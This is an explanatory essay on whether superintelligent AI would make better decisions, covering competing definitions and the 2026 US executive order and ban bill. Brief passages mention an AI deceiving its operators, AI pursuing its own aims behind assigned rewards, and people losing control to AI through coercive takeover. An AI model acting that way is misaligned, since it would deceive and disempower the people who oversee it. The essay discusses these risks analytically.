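# Would superintelligent AI make better decisions, and what would "superintelligence" have to mean?

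## The claim and the steps it depends on

Superintelligence most commonly means an AI system that greatly outperforms humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, though researchers, lawmakers and companies also use the word in narrower and looser senses. Several companies are trying to build such a system. Many people who favour the attempt reason that AI that solves problems better than people can will also make better decisions, and that better decisions will benefit humanity.

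The reasoning usually begins with recursive self-improvement, as it does in Rafizadeh's (2026) Arab News column, *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?* The term means AI that redesigns and upgrades its own intelligence without continuing human help. According to Rafizadeh, many researchers think this could let machines pass the best humans in most intellectual fields within a short time, and then solve problems that might take people centuries. The column is optimistic, but it runs under a caption warning that people must take seriously the risk of machines seizing control.

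Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made larger promises in his 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age". He predicted that "astounding triumphs" such as fixing the climate, establishing a space colony and discovering all of physics would eventually become commonplace (quoted in Capital Brief's *Altman's AI utopia*). In *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, the philosopher Tanya de Villiers-Botha (2025) treats these promises as typical of a genre, alongside the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 forecast that ageing and illness would be reversible and that hunger and poverty would be solved. The list has changed little since, and Global Policy Journal's *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity* (February 2026) still includes incurable diseases, climate change and poverty. Some supporters are more guarded. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024), who runs the AI company Anthropic,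 describes what the world might look like if everything goes right, but calls the details guesses.

The items on these lists are different kinds of problem. Discovering the laws of physics mostly requires new knowledge. Fixing the climate also requires governments, firms and households to choose among energy sources, land uses and taxes, often against their short-term interests and without knowing how each choice will turn out. The argument that superintelligent AI would make the world better because it solves problems has to cover both kinds, and it needs more premises than its supporters usually state.

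### Four steps

Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. The system solves problems better than humans.
2. A better problem solver makes better decisions.
3. Decisions that are better by the system's standard are better for people.
4. People would adopt the decisions, and the gains would outweigh the costs and risks of building the system.

In step 1, problem solving means finding an answer that meets a stated test of success. The step compares AI with humans, so its strength depends on which humans are meant. A top expert is much harder to beat than an average person, and a large organisation or a team that already uses AI tools is harder to beat than an expert working alone. Rafizadeth means top human performance. Someone who thinks no company will reach that level for decades rejects step 1 but can still accept the later steps, which concern what would follow if a company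 did.

Step 2 adds uncertainty. A decision is a choice among options whose results depend on facts the chooser may not know. An engineer might calculate the load on any bridge design without error and still not know whether the town will need a bridge in thirty years. The engineer can test the calculation today but must wait thirty years to test the decision to build. A critic can therefore accept that AI will be the best engineer in the world and still doubt that it will be the best judge of which bridges to build.

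Even if it is, it would be choosing well by some standard, and step 3 assumes that this standard matches what is good for people. Supporters have a reason to expect a match. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) sets out the argument that someone who reasons and learns better in general might be expected to reason better about morality too. But the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that people would find it hard to give a superintelligent system sensible instructions in the first place, setting aside the more familiar worry that it might not obey them. If he is right, step 3 could fail even if the machine obeys perfectly and makes excellent decisions by the standard its owners gave it.

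Step 4 combines two separate matters, adoption and cost. An excellent climate plan has no effect if no parliament passes it. Adoption can also go too far. In *On visions of a good future for humanity*, Growiec (2026) imagines people giving up control to AI, partly and voluntarily at first, and then finding the change permanent and coercive. They adopt the system's decisions, but eventually they can no longer refuse them.

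De Villiers-Botha describes a proposal to speed up AI development despite its heavy use of energy and water, in the hope that the resulting superintelligence will repair the climate. She cites a report that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, favoured committing fully to data centres because he expected the world to miss its climate goals anyway. She concludes that the evidence does not justify running large risks for the sake of superintelligence. Someone who expected the finished system to make excellent decisions could still agree with her if building it were harmful or risky enough.

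Altman is as sure of step 1 as he was in 2024, perhaps surer, but he now attaches conditions to step 4. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in a podcast released on December 6, 2026, Altman predicted nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold. He also called for limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself, because his confidence that nothing would go wrong for people was "not super-high".

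The conclusion needs all four steps, and enthusiasts tend to overlook how much this lowers its probability. Someone who is fairly confident in each step, giving it an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are, should give the whole argument a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, which makes it more likely false than true.

Superintelligence could still be beneficial if one step fails. People could keep the decisions for themselves and use the system only to find answers. If it designed a drug that cured the common cold, doctors could run trials, regulators could approve or reject it, and patients could choose whether to take it. This use is more modest and avoids step 2 almost entirely. It still depends on the last two steps, because somebody has to pick which problems the system works on, and the benefits have to exceed the cost of building it.

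### Options, states of the world and a score

Decision theory gives the word "better" in step 2 a more exact meaning. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, use it to ask what intelligence can contribute to a choice. In their framework, a decision maker faces a set of options, C, and the world could be in any of a set of possible states, S. One of these, written s\*, is the true state, but the decision maker does not know which. A welfare function, w(c, s), scores how good each option c would be in each state s. Ideally the decision maker would choose the option with the highest w(c, s\*), but that is impossible without knowing s\*.

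Suppose, for example, that a health service has to order flu vaccine in spring, before anyone knows how bad the winter will be. Two suppliers offer a large order at the same price, but supplier B delivers late. With invented scores, the choice might look like this:

| Option | Mild winter | Severe winter |
|---|---|---|
| Small order | 12 | 4 |
| Large order from supplier A | 6 | 8 |
| Large order from supplier B | 6 | 5 |

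Ordering from B makes no sense, because it does as well as ordering from A in a mild winter and worse in a severe one. Decision theorists call an option dominated if some other option d has a w(d, s) that is at least as high in every state and higher in at least one. Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus that a decision maker should discard dominated options, provided that finding them takes no effort. Anyone can find them among three options, but with a million options and a thousand states the search is a hard computational problem, and a powerful problem solver would have an obvious advantage.

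Of the two remaining options, the small order is better in a mild winter and the large order is better in a severe one. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote in 1967 that situations with a best decision rule are "rare and uninteresting". If the service can put a probability p on a severe winter, it can compare average scores. The small order averages 12 − 8p and the large order 6 + 2p, so the large order is better when p is above 0.6. If the service has no credible value for p, it might look only at the worst case and choose the large order, whose lowest score is 6, against 4 for the small order. Both methods are reasonable, but they disagree for any p below 0.6.

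An AI adviser could improve this decision by finding a supplier nobody had thought of, which would enlarge C, or by extracting a better estimate of p from the records of past winters, if they contain one. The theory also requires the decision maker to list the possible states beforehand, and the adviser might notice that the table has no column for a winter in which a new strain makes the vaccine useless. But no amount of data on influenza will settle the scores, because they depend on whether a death at eighty should count the same as a death at eight, which is a question about what the health service is for.

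The same notation separates the steps of the argument. Step 1 is about searching the options well, step 2 is about choosing among them when s\* is unknown, and step 3 is about whether w scores what matters to people. The second half of step 4 is itself a decision, with options such as building quickly, building slowly and not building, and with states of the world that nobody can yet rule out.

### Good decisions and good results

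Decision quality is how good a choice was given the information and aims at the time, although people often judge decisions by how they turned out. A bet that wins £100 with 60% probability and otherwise loses £100 is worth £20 on average (0.6 × £100 − 0.4 × £100), so taking it can be sensible. It still loses four times in ten, and losing doesn't by itself make the choice a bad one. Similarly, someone who accepts the other side of the bet and wins has made a poor choice and been lucky.

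Whether to take a bet with a 60% chance of winning £100 and a 40% chance of losing £100 depends on the chooser's aims as well as the odds. Losing £100 hurts someone with plenty of savings about as much as winning £100 helps, but it hurts much more if that was their last £100 and they needed it for rent. The bet breaks even when the loss matters one and a half times as much as the gain, since 0.6 × 1 = 0.4 × 1.5. If the loss matters more than that, the right decision is to refuse. Two equally intelligent people can therefore choose differently without either making a mistake.

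If a reliable friend could tell the gambler beforehand whether the next bet would win, the gambler would take only the winning bets, and the average value of the opportunity would rise from £20 to £60. A cleverer gambler without the tip would still average £20, because the odds alone allow nothing better. A claim that AI will decide better may rest on better reasoning from the same facts or on access to more facts, and each needs separate evidence.

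Because good decisions can have bad results, and bad decisions good ones, there is also a limit to what anyone can learn from a track record. Someone who rightly takes ten such bets still has about a 17% chance of being behind at the end, and after a hundred the chance is below 2%. If an AI system makes thousands of similar decisions, such as how much stock a shop should hold, people can soon tell whether it makes them well. Decisions about whether to go to war or how to respond to a new pandemic are rare, and no two are the same. A government that followed an AI system's advice on one of them would learn little about the quality of the advice from a single result. It would have to examine the system's reasoning instead, which becomes harder the more that reasoning exceeds human understanding. Altman gives a similar reason for wanting limits. Sanders reports Altman's view that things people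 cannot understand may also be harder for them to control.

### Good for whom

Supporters of superintelligence say it would be beneficial but seldom say to whom. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* calls the usual answers about what the benefits are and why they would be worth the risks "shockingly under-developed". Much of the vagueness comes from confusing three meanings of "beneficial", which differ in whose welfare the function w counts.

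On the narrowest reading, AI is beneficial if it is good for its user. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, takes a position close to this in *The Future is for Everyone*. He bases prosperity on individual empowerment and expects each person to become more capable of shaping the future as everyone gains more powerful tools. That is plausible for inventing and learning, but less so where people compete. If an AI agent negotiates a lower price for a buyer, the seller loses the difference. If the seller has an equally good agent, both may end up paying for software that doesn't change the price.

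A wider reading counts everyone now alive, whether or not they use the system. It covers promises to end poverty or cure disease, as well as harms to bystanders, such as people who live with the pollution from a data centre's power supply. It also covers effects that health and income figures would not show. The Global Policy Journal article, for example, lists benefits and then warns that superintelligence could erode human dignity.

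The widest reading counts everyone affected, including people not yet born, which can reverse the judgment of whether a decision is good. Giving antibiotics too freely helps patients today but leaves their grandchildren with resistant infections. The plan to burn more fuel now for the sake of a superintelligence that will repair the climate later has the opposite pattern, with early harms and hoped-for later benefits. De Villiers-Botha considers the argument that those benefits could outweigh any present harm, however calamitous, and rejects it because she finds no good reason to expect them. Someone who counts only people now alive can reject the plan more simply, since many of them would suffer the harms and die before the benefits came.

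## How researchers have defined superintelligence

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave one of the earliest definitions of superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that can "far surpass" even the cleverest person at "all the intellectual activities" people engage in. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he expected such machines to improve themselves recursively, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

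His definition is broader than his argument requires. A machine that beat people only at designing machines could start an intelligence explosion even if it gave poor advice about everything else. But his definition covers all intellectual activities, including medicine, diplomacy and the running of governments. In the same paper he wrote that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine. He also called the first one the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. A machine could meet his definition without being docile.

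In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, from social skills and "general wisdom" to creativity in science. It could run on one computer, a network or living tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. Wisdom is the important criterion for decisions, and a system that only calculated quickly would not meet it, since few people would call that wise. But Bostrom gives no test for wisdom, and Tanya de Villiers-Botha complains in *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* that enthusiasts rarely explain how superintelligence would solve problems such as poverty.

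In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom left out his earlier list of abilities and defined a superintelligence as any intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". Performance is easier to test than wisdom, which now counts only if somebody treats it as a domain of interest. The book also gives a looser definition, which requires only that an intellect be far better than today's best human minds in "many very general cognitive domains". Bostrom conceded that this was vague, as the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) points out. A system far better than anyone at science, engineering and strategy, but poor at comforting the bereaved or writing jokes, might meet the looser definition but not the stricter one.

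### Definitions from Google DeepMind

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind later tried to make such comparisons more exact. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) focuses mainly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks. It sorts systems by performance and generality. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one "outperforms 100% of humans". Only a system that is Superhuman across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, counts as artificial superintelligence (ASI).

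This definition sets no minimum margin. A system that narrowly beats the best person at each task qualifies, whereas Good's machine had to "far surpass" people. The margin affects how much people would benefit. If the best human forecaster is right 80% of the time and a machine is right 81%, the machine is superhuman at forecasting, but a government that switched to it would barely notice the improvement.

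Morris and colleagues also left open which tasks belong on the list and how many of them a system must pass. They expected the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, because individual people are also better at some tasks than others and still count as generally intelligent. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the scheme treats every system as either narrow or general. They proposed five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied the tasks are.

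*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more demanding definition. Two of its authors also helped develop the earlier levels. In the paper, AGI means a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks, while an ASI must exceed "large human-expert collectives" on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. One such collective would be tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, working on a single problem for ten years. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

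The experts in this comparison may use only the technology of 2010. Without such a limit, the baseline would rise as people's tools improved. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition that avoids picking a year, under which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They rejected it partly because people might take it to mean that humans were obsolete. Even if a system needed no help with its reasoning, people would still have to use it for things they found worthwhile.

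### A formula for intelligence

Each of these definitions compares AI with humans, but *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) offers a measure that needs no human baseline. It informally defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and its environment is whatever responds to those actions. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent earns a reward if it correctly guesses how many heads will appear. The agent should always guess one head if the coins are fair, but an intelligent agent would notice if they were biased and change its guess.

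The formal score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The agent is π, and Υ(π) is its score. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards stay within that scale. These can include chance events, such as coin tosses, as long as a program can compute the probabilities.

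K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print it. A long random string has a high K because the program usually has to contain the whole string. Each environment is weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves its weight. The score is the weighted sum of the agent's results across environments, with simpler environments counting more.

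Equal weights wouldn't work, because E is infinite. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on it too. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its next value is 58. The data alone can't show which rule is right, and an agent that always preferred such polynomials would do badly on most tests.

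Suppose, for illustration, that there were only two environments, with K values of 3 and 5:

| Environment | K | Weight | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Complex | 5 | 1/32 = 0.03125 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Agent A scores 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.2, or about 0.119. Agent B scores 0.125 × 0.6 + 0.03125 × 1.0, or about 0.106. A ranks as more intelligent, even though B scores a perfect 1.0 in the complex environment and A scores only 0.2 there. With equal weights, B would rank higher, averaging 0.8 to A's 0.55.

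The ranking is also sensitive to program length, which depends partly on the programming language. If the shortest description of the complex environment were 4 bits long instead of 5, its weight would double and B would win, about 0.138 to 0.125. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language can add only a limited amount to any program, and they expect that amount to be small for reasonable choices, but in this example one bit is enough to reverse the ranking.

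Dominitz and Manski welcome the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments, but they reject giving simpler environments more weight. They find "simplicity" vague and say that people differ enormously in how they interpret it. They also know of no serious basis for believing that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. Elementary particles combine into molecules and galaxies, and individual people combine into firms and nations, so simplicity and complexity exist side by side. They accept that simplicity can be useful in an algorithm, for instance because simple rules can generalise better to new data, but this does not show that the world is simple.

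The charge of vagueness is the weaker of their objections, since K is exact once someone has chosen a programming language. The objection to the weighting is harder to answer. With infinitely many environments, nearly all the weights must be tiny, or their total would be infinite. But this doesn't explain why the weight should halve with every extra bit of K, or why a system's results in short, tidy puzzles should count for more than its results in running a hospital. People who want help with the climate or poverty care mostly about complicated environments full of other people, to which the formula gives very little weight.

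Genewein and colleagues discuss restricting the score to tasks of current and future human interest, but accept that a strict restriction would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees that make the theory attractive. These guarantees concern AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score. Nobody can build AIXI because no program can compute K for every environment, so researchers can only approximate the agent and the score. Genewein and colleagues therefore use the formula loosely, to support the idea of a continuum of machine intelligence from AGI through ASI to AIXI.

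### Breadth, margin and human baseline

The definitions that set a threshold differ mainly in how many tasks they cover, by how much the system must win, and whom it must beat:

| Definition | Breadth | Margin | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | All intellectual activities | "Far surpass" | Any individual, however clever |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Practically every field, including wisdom and social skills | "Much smarter" | The best human brains |
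| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly exceeds" | Humans, without saying which |
| Morris and colleagues | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Any | Every individual |
| Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Reliably better, and perhaps ten times faster | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts |

Whether superintelligence would improve decisions depends most on the baseline. Governments, central banks and companies make many of the most important decisions, and they already combine the work of thousands of people. A system that beat every individual economist might still be worse than a finance ministry at writing a budget. Of the definitions in the table, only the one from Genewein's team rules this out. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building superintelligence, similarly requires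 a system to outperform "collective human expertise".

Researchers who compare a system with individual people must still choose which people to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Morris's team compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so it would compare an English essay with essays by people who are literate and fluent in English. Most adults who finished secondary school can't read an X-ray, so a system could do better than 99% of them and still be worse than almost every radiologist. In a country with 50 million adults, half a million people are in the top 1% at any task. Burnell and colleagues therefore warn against drawing firm conclusions from a score in the 99th percentile, even if a system achieves it in every area they test.

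Researchers also have to choose whether the humans they compare AI with may use tools. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. Comparing it with someone who drives without modern safety aids would be misleading, because people deciding whether to allow self-driving cars want to know whether they are safer than the cars already on the road. The same applies to advice. If doctors already use AI to check their diagnoses, a hospital considering a new system should compare it with those doctors, not with doctors working from memory.

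*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human baseline altogether, on the grounds that human intelligence is a collection of specialised abilities that evolved under particular pressures. It proposes measuring instead how quickly and efficiently a system learns important new tasks, including tasks that humans can't do. That may be a good target for engineers, but the claim that AI would make better decisions still requires a comparison, in practice with whoever would otherwise decide.

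### Testing the definitions

Stockfish, a chess program, plays better than any human. Morris and colleagues class it as superhuman but narrow, and it isn't a superintelligence under any definition in the table. Legg and Hutter use their formula to calculate that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov, would score lower than a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. The basic program would play terrible chess, but it could learn a little in almost any environment, while Deep Blue could do nothing outside chess.

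A large company is harder to classify, since it can design aircraft and run hospitals, which no individual can do. Bostrom excluded companies in 1998 because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. He gave a similar example about science, pointing out that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Good's definition excludes companies because they aren't machines. Genewein and colleagues treat a large corporation as roughly the standard that an ASI must beat. However, they allow the ASI itself to be a collective of millions of copies, so a group can qualify if its members are AI. (Bostrom's book also discusses collective superintelligence as one possible form.)

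If companies counted as superintelligences, superintelligence would have existed for a long time, and people could check whether it had improved decisions. The evidence would be mixed, since companies have developed vaccines but have also sold cigarettes. Under the stricter definitions this record is only an analogy, but it shows that a group can be much better than any individual at solving problems without choosing goals that are good for everybody.

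An AI system could prove major theorems but be poor at judging research plans. AI can already prove major theorems. Genewein and colleagues list among its recent feats a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many written so that a computer can check them. Proving a theorem is a checkable problem because someone can test the proof line by line, while choosing a research plan is a decision because nobody knows beforehand which plan will work.

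Such a system fails Good's definition if some clever person judges plans better, because planning research is an intellectual activity and his definition covers all intellectual activities. It might pass the 2014 definition, since "virtually all" leaves room for a few gaps, and the one from Morris's team, which also leaves room for gaps. That team's list of tasks does include knowing when to ask for help, which could save the system from its own bad plans. Genewein's team also writes "virtually all", but the gap matters more in its test because a group working for ten years on one problem has to decide repeatedly what to try next and when to give up. A system that did this badly would probably lose to the group even if it were better at every calculation.

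A definition that permits a few exceptions can support step 1 of the argument for superintelligence, that the system solves problems better than people, without including the ability that step 2 needs, which is good judgement about plans. In a list of a thousand cognitive tasks, judging plans might be only one, and a system that outperformed people on the other 999 would score 99.9%. But good judgement about plans affects the value of nearly everything else a research organisation does.

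### Whether intelligence is one quantity

De Villiers-Botha argues in *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* that intelligence isn't a single quantity like height, although the idea of AI with more intelligence than humans seems to assume it is. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have very different abilities, which usually serve each animal well enough in the life it leads. It makes little sense to ask whether a bat is more intelligent than a bee without specifying at what. She adds that more intelligence could harm an animal if the extra ability used more energy or gave it more information than it could sort through in time.

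She applies the last point to AI too. A machine with the highest possible ability in every dimension might need so much computing power and time that its climate plan would arrive too late. A useful system would have to recognise which information matters to human problems and ignore the rest. So calling a system "more intelligent" doesn't show that it would be useful unless we also specify the abilities and the problem.

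The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a related criticism of Bostrom's book. He said it assumes that intelligence has a single well-defined value, and he observed that elephants have bigger brains than mice but are not superintelligent by comparison. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that the book treats the single scale as a simplification and allows for a profile of many abilities. It quotes Bostrom's remark that if a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, "we would have no idea of what such an AI could actually do", because it might be brilliant at IQ questions and incapable of much else.

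MIRI argues that the important predictions don't depend on measuring intelligence on a single scale. An AI that became better at programming could improve its own programming ability and many other abilities, whether or not anyone could combine them into one score. More generally, researchers can compare performance task by task. If a system does at least as well as every human at every task, and better at some, it is ahead under any sensible way of combining the results. Similarly, a decision-maker can reject a dominated option without knowing how likely each state of the world is.

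This reply works well for a system that is ahead at every task. When a system is ahead at some tasks and behind at others, the answer depends on how much each task counts. Current systems have uneven abilities. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the abilities of several AI systems in eight areas. Language, social cognition and memory for facts were among the strongest. Planning and simulating actions, reasoning about how to reach a goal, and keeping track of objects that are out of sight were among the weakest. The order was much the same across systems. The levels are probably out of date, because the most capable systems compared belonged to the Gemini 3 generation, which Google has since replaced, but weak planning is a serious gap in a system that is supposed to make decisions.

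A single score can hide or expose such gaps, depending on how it is calculated. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) combines scores for ten abilities using a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them and so penalises uneven systems. For example, if two abilities have equal weight, a system that scores 1.0 and 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.55, higher than that of a system that scores 0.5 on both. Its geometric mean is only about 0.32, lower than the other system's 0.5. Multiplying is more realistic if a bad plan can ruin good engineering, but adding is fairer if people can use the system's engineering and do the planning themselves.

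*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that good performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that whoever claims success usually picks the tasks. A company could drop the tasks its system fails and announce that the system beats humans at everything on the list. The paper also gives the strongest defence of judging by performance. If a system produces expert-quality results across a wide range of paid work, asking for some further kind of generality can look like metaphysics. That is a fair reply to someone who doubts that the system is useful, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether to trust it with an untested task.

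There are many kinds of intelligence, which doesn't make superintelligence impossible or meaningless but does mean that anyone who uses the word should be ready to say which tasks a system is better at. For decisions, those tasks would have to include weighing uncertain evidence, planning and noticing badly posed questions, as well as the tasks that already have convenient tests.

### What the definitions say about aims

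Suppose a system is superhuman at every task researchers have measured, but nobody knows what it would try to achieve without human supervision. If the measured tasks were broad enough, it would count as superintelligent under every definition in the table, with one possible exception.

The exception is the 1998 definition, because it mentions general wisdom. If being wise includes wanting the right things, a system with terrible aims couldn't qualify. But Bostrom evidently didn't rely on wisdom to guarantee good aims. His *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* uses almost the same definition, wisdom included, and still discusses what motivations people ought to give a superintelligence and the need to make them "human-friendly".

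Google DeepMind's researchers separate ability from aims more explicitly. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. They count risk-taking and agreement with human values as tendencies, which their tests of ability leave out. Morris and colleagues warn that a system able to outperform its operators might deceive them to reach a goal they had specified badly. Their separate scale of autonomy does assume good behaviour at its top level, where AI acts without continuous human oversight. They assume that such a system can act in line with people's wishes and consult them when appropriate. But they treat autonomy as a choice for designers and users, so a system could be an ASI without being autonomous.

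The Legg–Hutter formula leaves out aims in a different way. The environment supplies the rewards, so the score measures how well an agent pursues goals set from outside. In the notation of decision theory, the welfare function w is given, and the agent only has to do well on it. An agent could earn a very high score by maximising a cigarette company's profits in one environment and curing lung cancer in another. It could also have aims of its own and pursue the rewards only while doing so served those aims.

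## What superintelligence means in law, politics and business

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they would have written "artificial intelligence" or "AI" (The White House, 2026). The US government therefore now uses the term for systems that don't have to outperform people at anything. Researchers who set a threshold for superintelligence disagree about how far a system must outperform people, but they all require it to outperform at least some of them.

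### Executive Order 14434

The executive order applies to agencies' letters, websites, reports and policy papers, but not to statutes. Existing regulations, contracts and grants also keep their wording for now, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

Trump had already told the United Nations that he would stop using the word "artificial" because it "makes it sound fake" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The order's stated reason is that today's frontier systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first spoke of artificial intelligence, and that they help Americans do things that used to be impossible in science, medicine and almost every other field (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

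That claim is about the most advanced systems, but the order's definition covers far more. The order gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in section 9401(3) of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. There the term means a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people have set. Such a system takes in information about its environment, turns that information into a model by automated analysis, and uses the model to generate options.

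An ordinary spam filter meets the order's definition of Super Intelligence. People set its objective, which is to keep junk out of the inbox, and it builds its model by counting words in messages that users have marked as spam. Suppose half of a user's mail is spam, and the word "lottery" appears in 5% of spam messages but only 0.1% of the rest. A new message containing the word is spam with a probability of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.001), or about 98%. That is a prediction. The filter's options are the inbox and the junk folder, and moving the message to the junk folder is a decision that changes a virtual environment. Programmers were writing filters like this more than twenty years ago.

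A spam filter that sent half of the user's real mail to the junk folder would still meet the definition, because it would be making predictions and decisions, and the definition sets no minimum standard for either. Calling a system Super Intelligence in this sense is therefore no reason to think that it solves problems better than people, which is step 1 of the argument that superintelligence would be beneficial.

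The definition may change. Trump gave his assistant for science and technology, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new federal definition of "super intelligence", along with possible changes to laws that refer to AI, as the lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* The deadline was November 28. Only Congress can put a new definition into statute, and on December 6 Giella still gave the borrowed definition as the order's own. Wiley's lawyers expect any new version to build on a speech in which Kratsios stressed economic growth, scientific discovery and national competitiveness. A definition that included these hoped-for results would assume what supporters of superintelligence need to show with evidence.

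Some politicians have refused to adopt the new term. Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" even if the federal government used "rebranded or different terminology". Representative Ted Lieu, also from California, predicted that Congress would not use "SI" for AI in general, but would reserve it for a frontier language model "close to" or past "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu's usage is nearer to the researchers', but he didn't say where the bar is, and "close to" would include systems that haven't reached it.

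Even agencies that comply have trouble being consistent. Giella found that the State Department describes Pax Silica, a programme to strengthen the AI supply chain, as its flagship effort on "Super Intelligence", then uses "AI" four times on the same page. A reader who knew only the research definitions might think that the programme was about machines more intelligent than any human and that "AI" referred to separate work.

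Jason Blazakis argues in Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) that the new name is more than a change of vocabulary, because it draws Trump into a dispute over whether AI will lead to utopia or disaster. But the word doesn't clearly favour either side, since Blazakis also explains that optimists associate superintelligence with abundance and pessimists with extinction. Trump mostly means it as praise, though he has also said that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

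### The Sanders–Casar bill

Six days before Trump signed the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Anyone who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill is one of the few attempts to define superintelligence precisely enough to punish people for building it. It is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

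*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, classes a system as a superintelligence if it meets either a human-level test or a disempowerment test. The human-level test covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or which someone could easily modify to reach that level. The disempowerment test covers systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government.

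The human-level test is easy to pass. A system only has to match people across a broad range of tasks, whereas Bostrom's 2014 definition requires it to greatly exceed them in virtually all domains. It is also unclear from the summary which people the system has to match. If they are typical adults, the leading models probably pass already, since they write software, translate, draft contracts and prove theorems at least as well as most people. Under Google DeepMind's scheme, a system at that level would be no more than "Competent" AGI, several levels below superintelligence.

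Sanders and Casar probably didn't intend to outlaw today's leading models. They also propose a temporary pause on advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, which would add little if the permanent ban already covered the same systems. Roll Call and the Associated Press made the ban's threshold sound higher than it is by describing a system that "exceeds" human cognition and leaving out the word "match". Because of that word, a developer whose model is about as good as a typical lawyer, accountant and programmer could be committing a crime rather than waiting for a permit.

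The phrase about easy modification has a precedent in a 2023 executive order, since revoked, by President Joe Biden. The order applied to certain large models that showed, or "could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that seriously threatened security, even if their developers had added safeguards against misuse. The reasoning was that safeguards can fail or be removed, so a model should be judged by what it could do without them.

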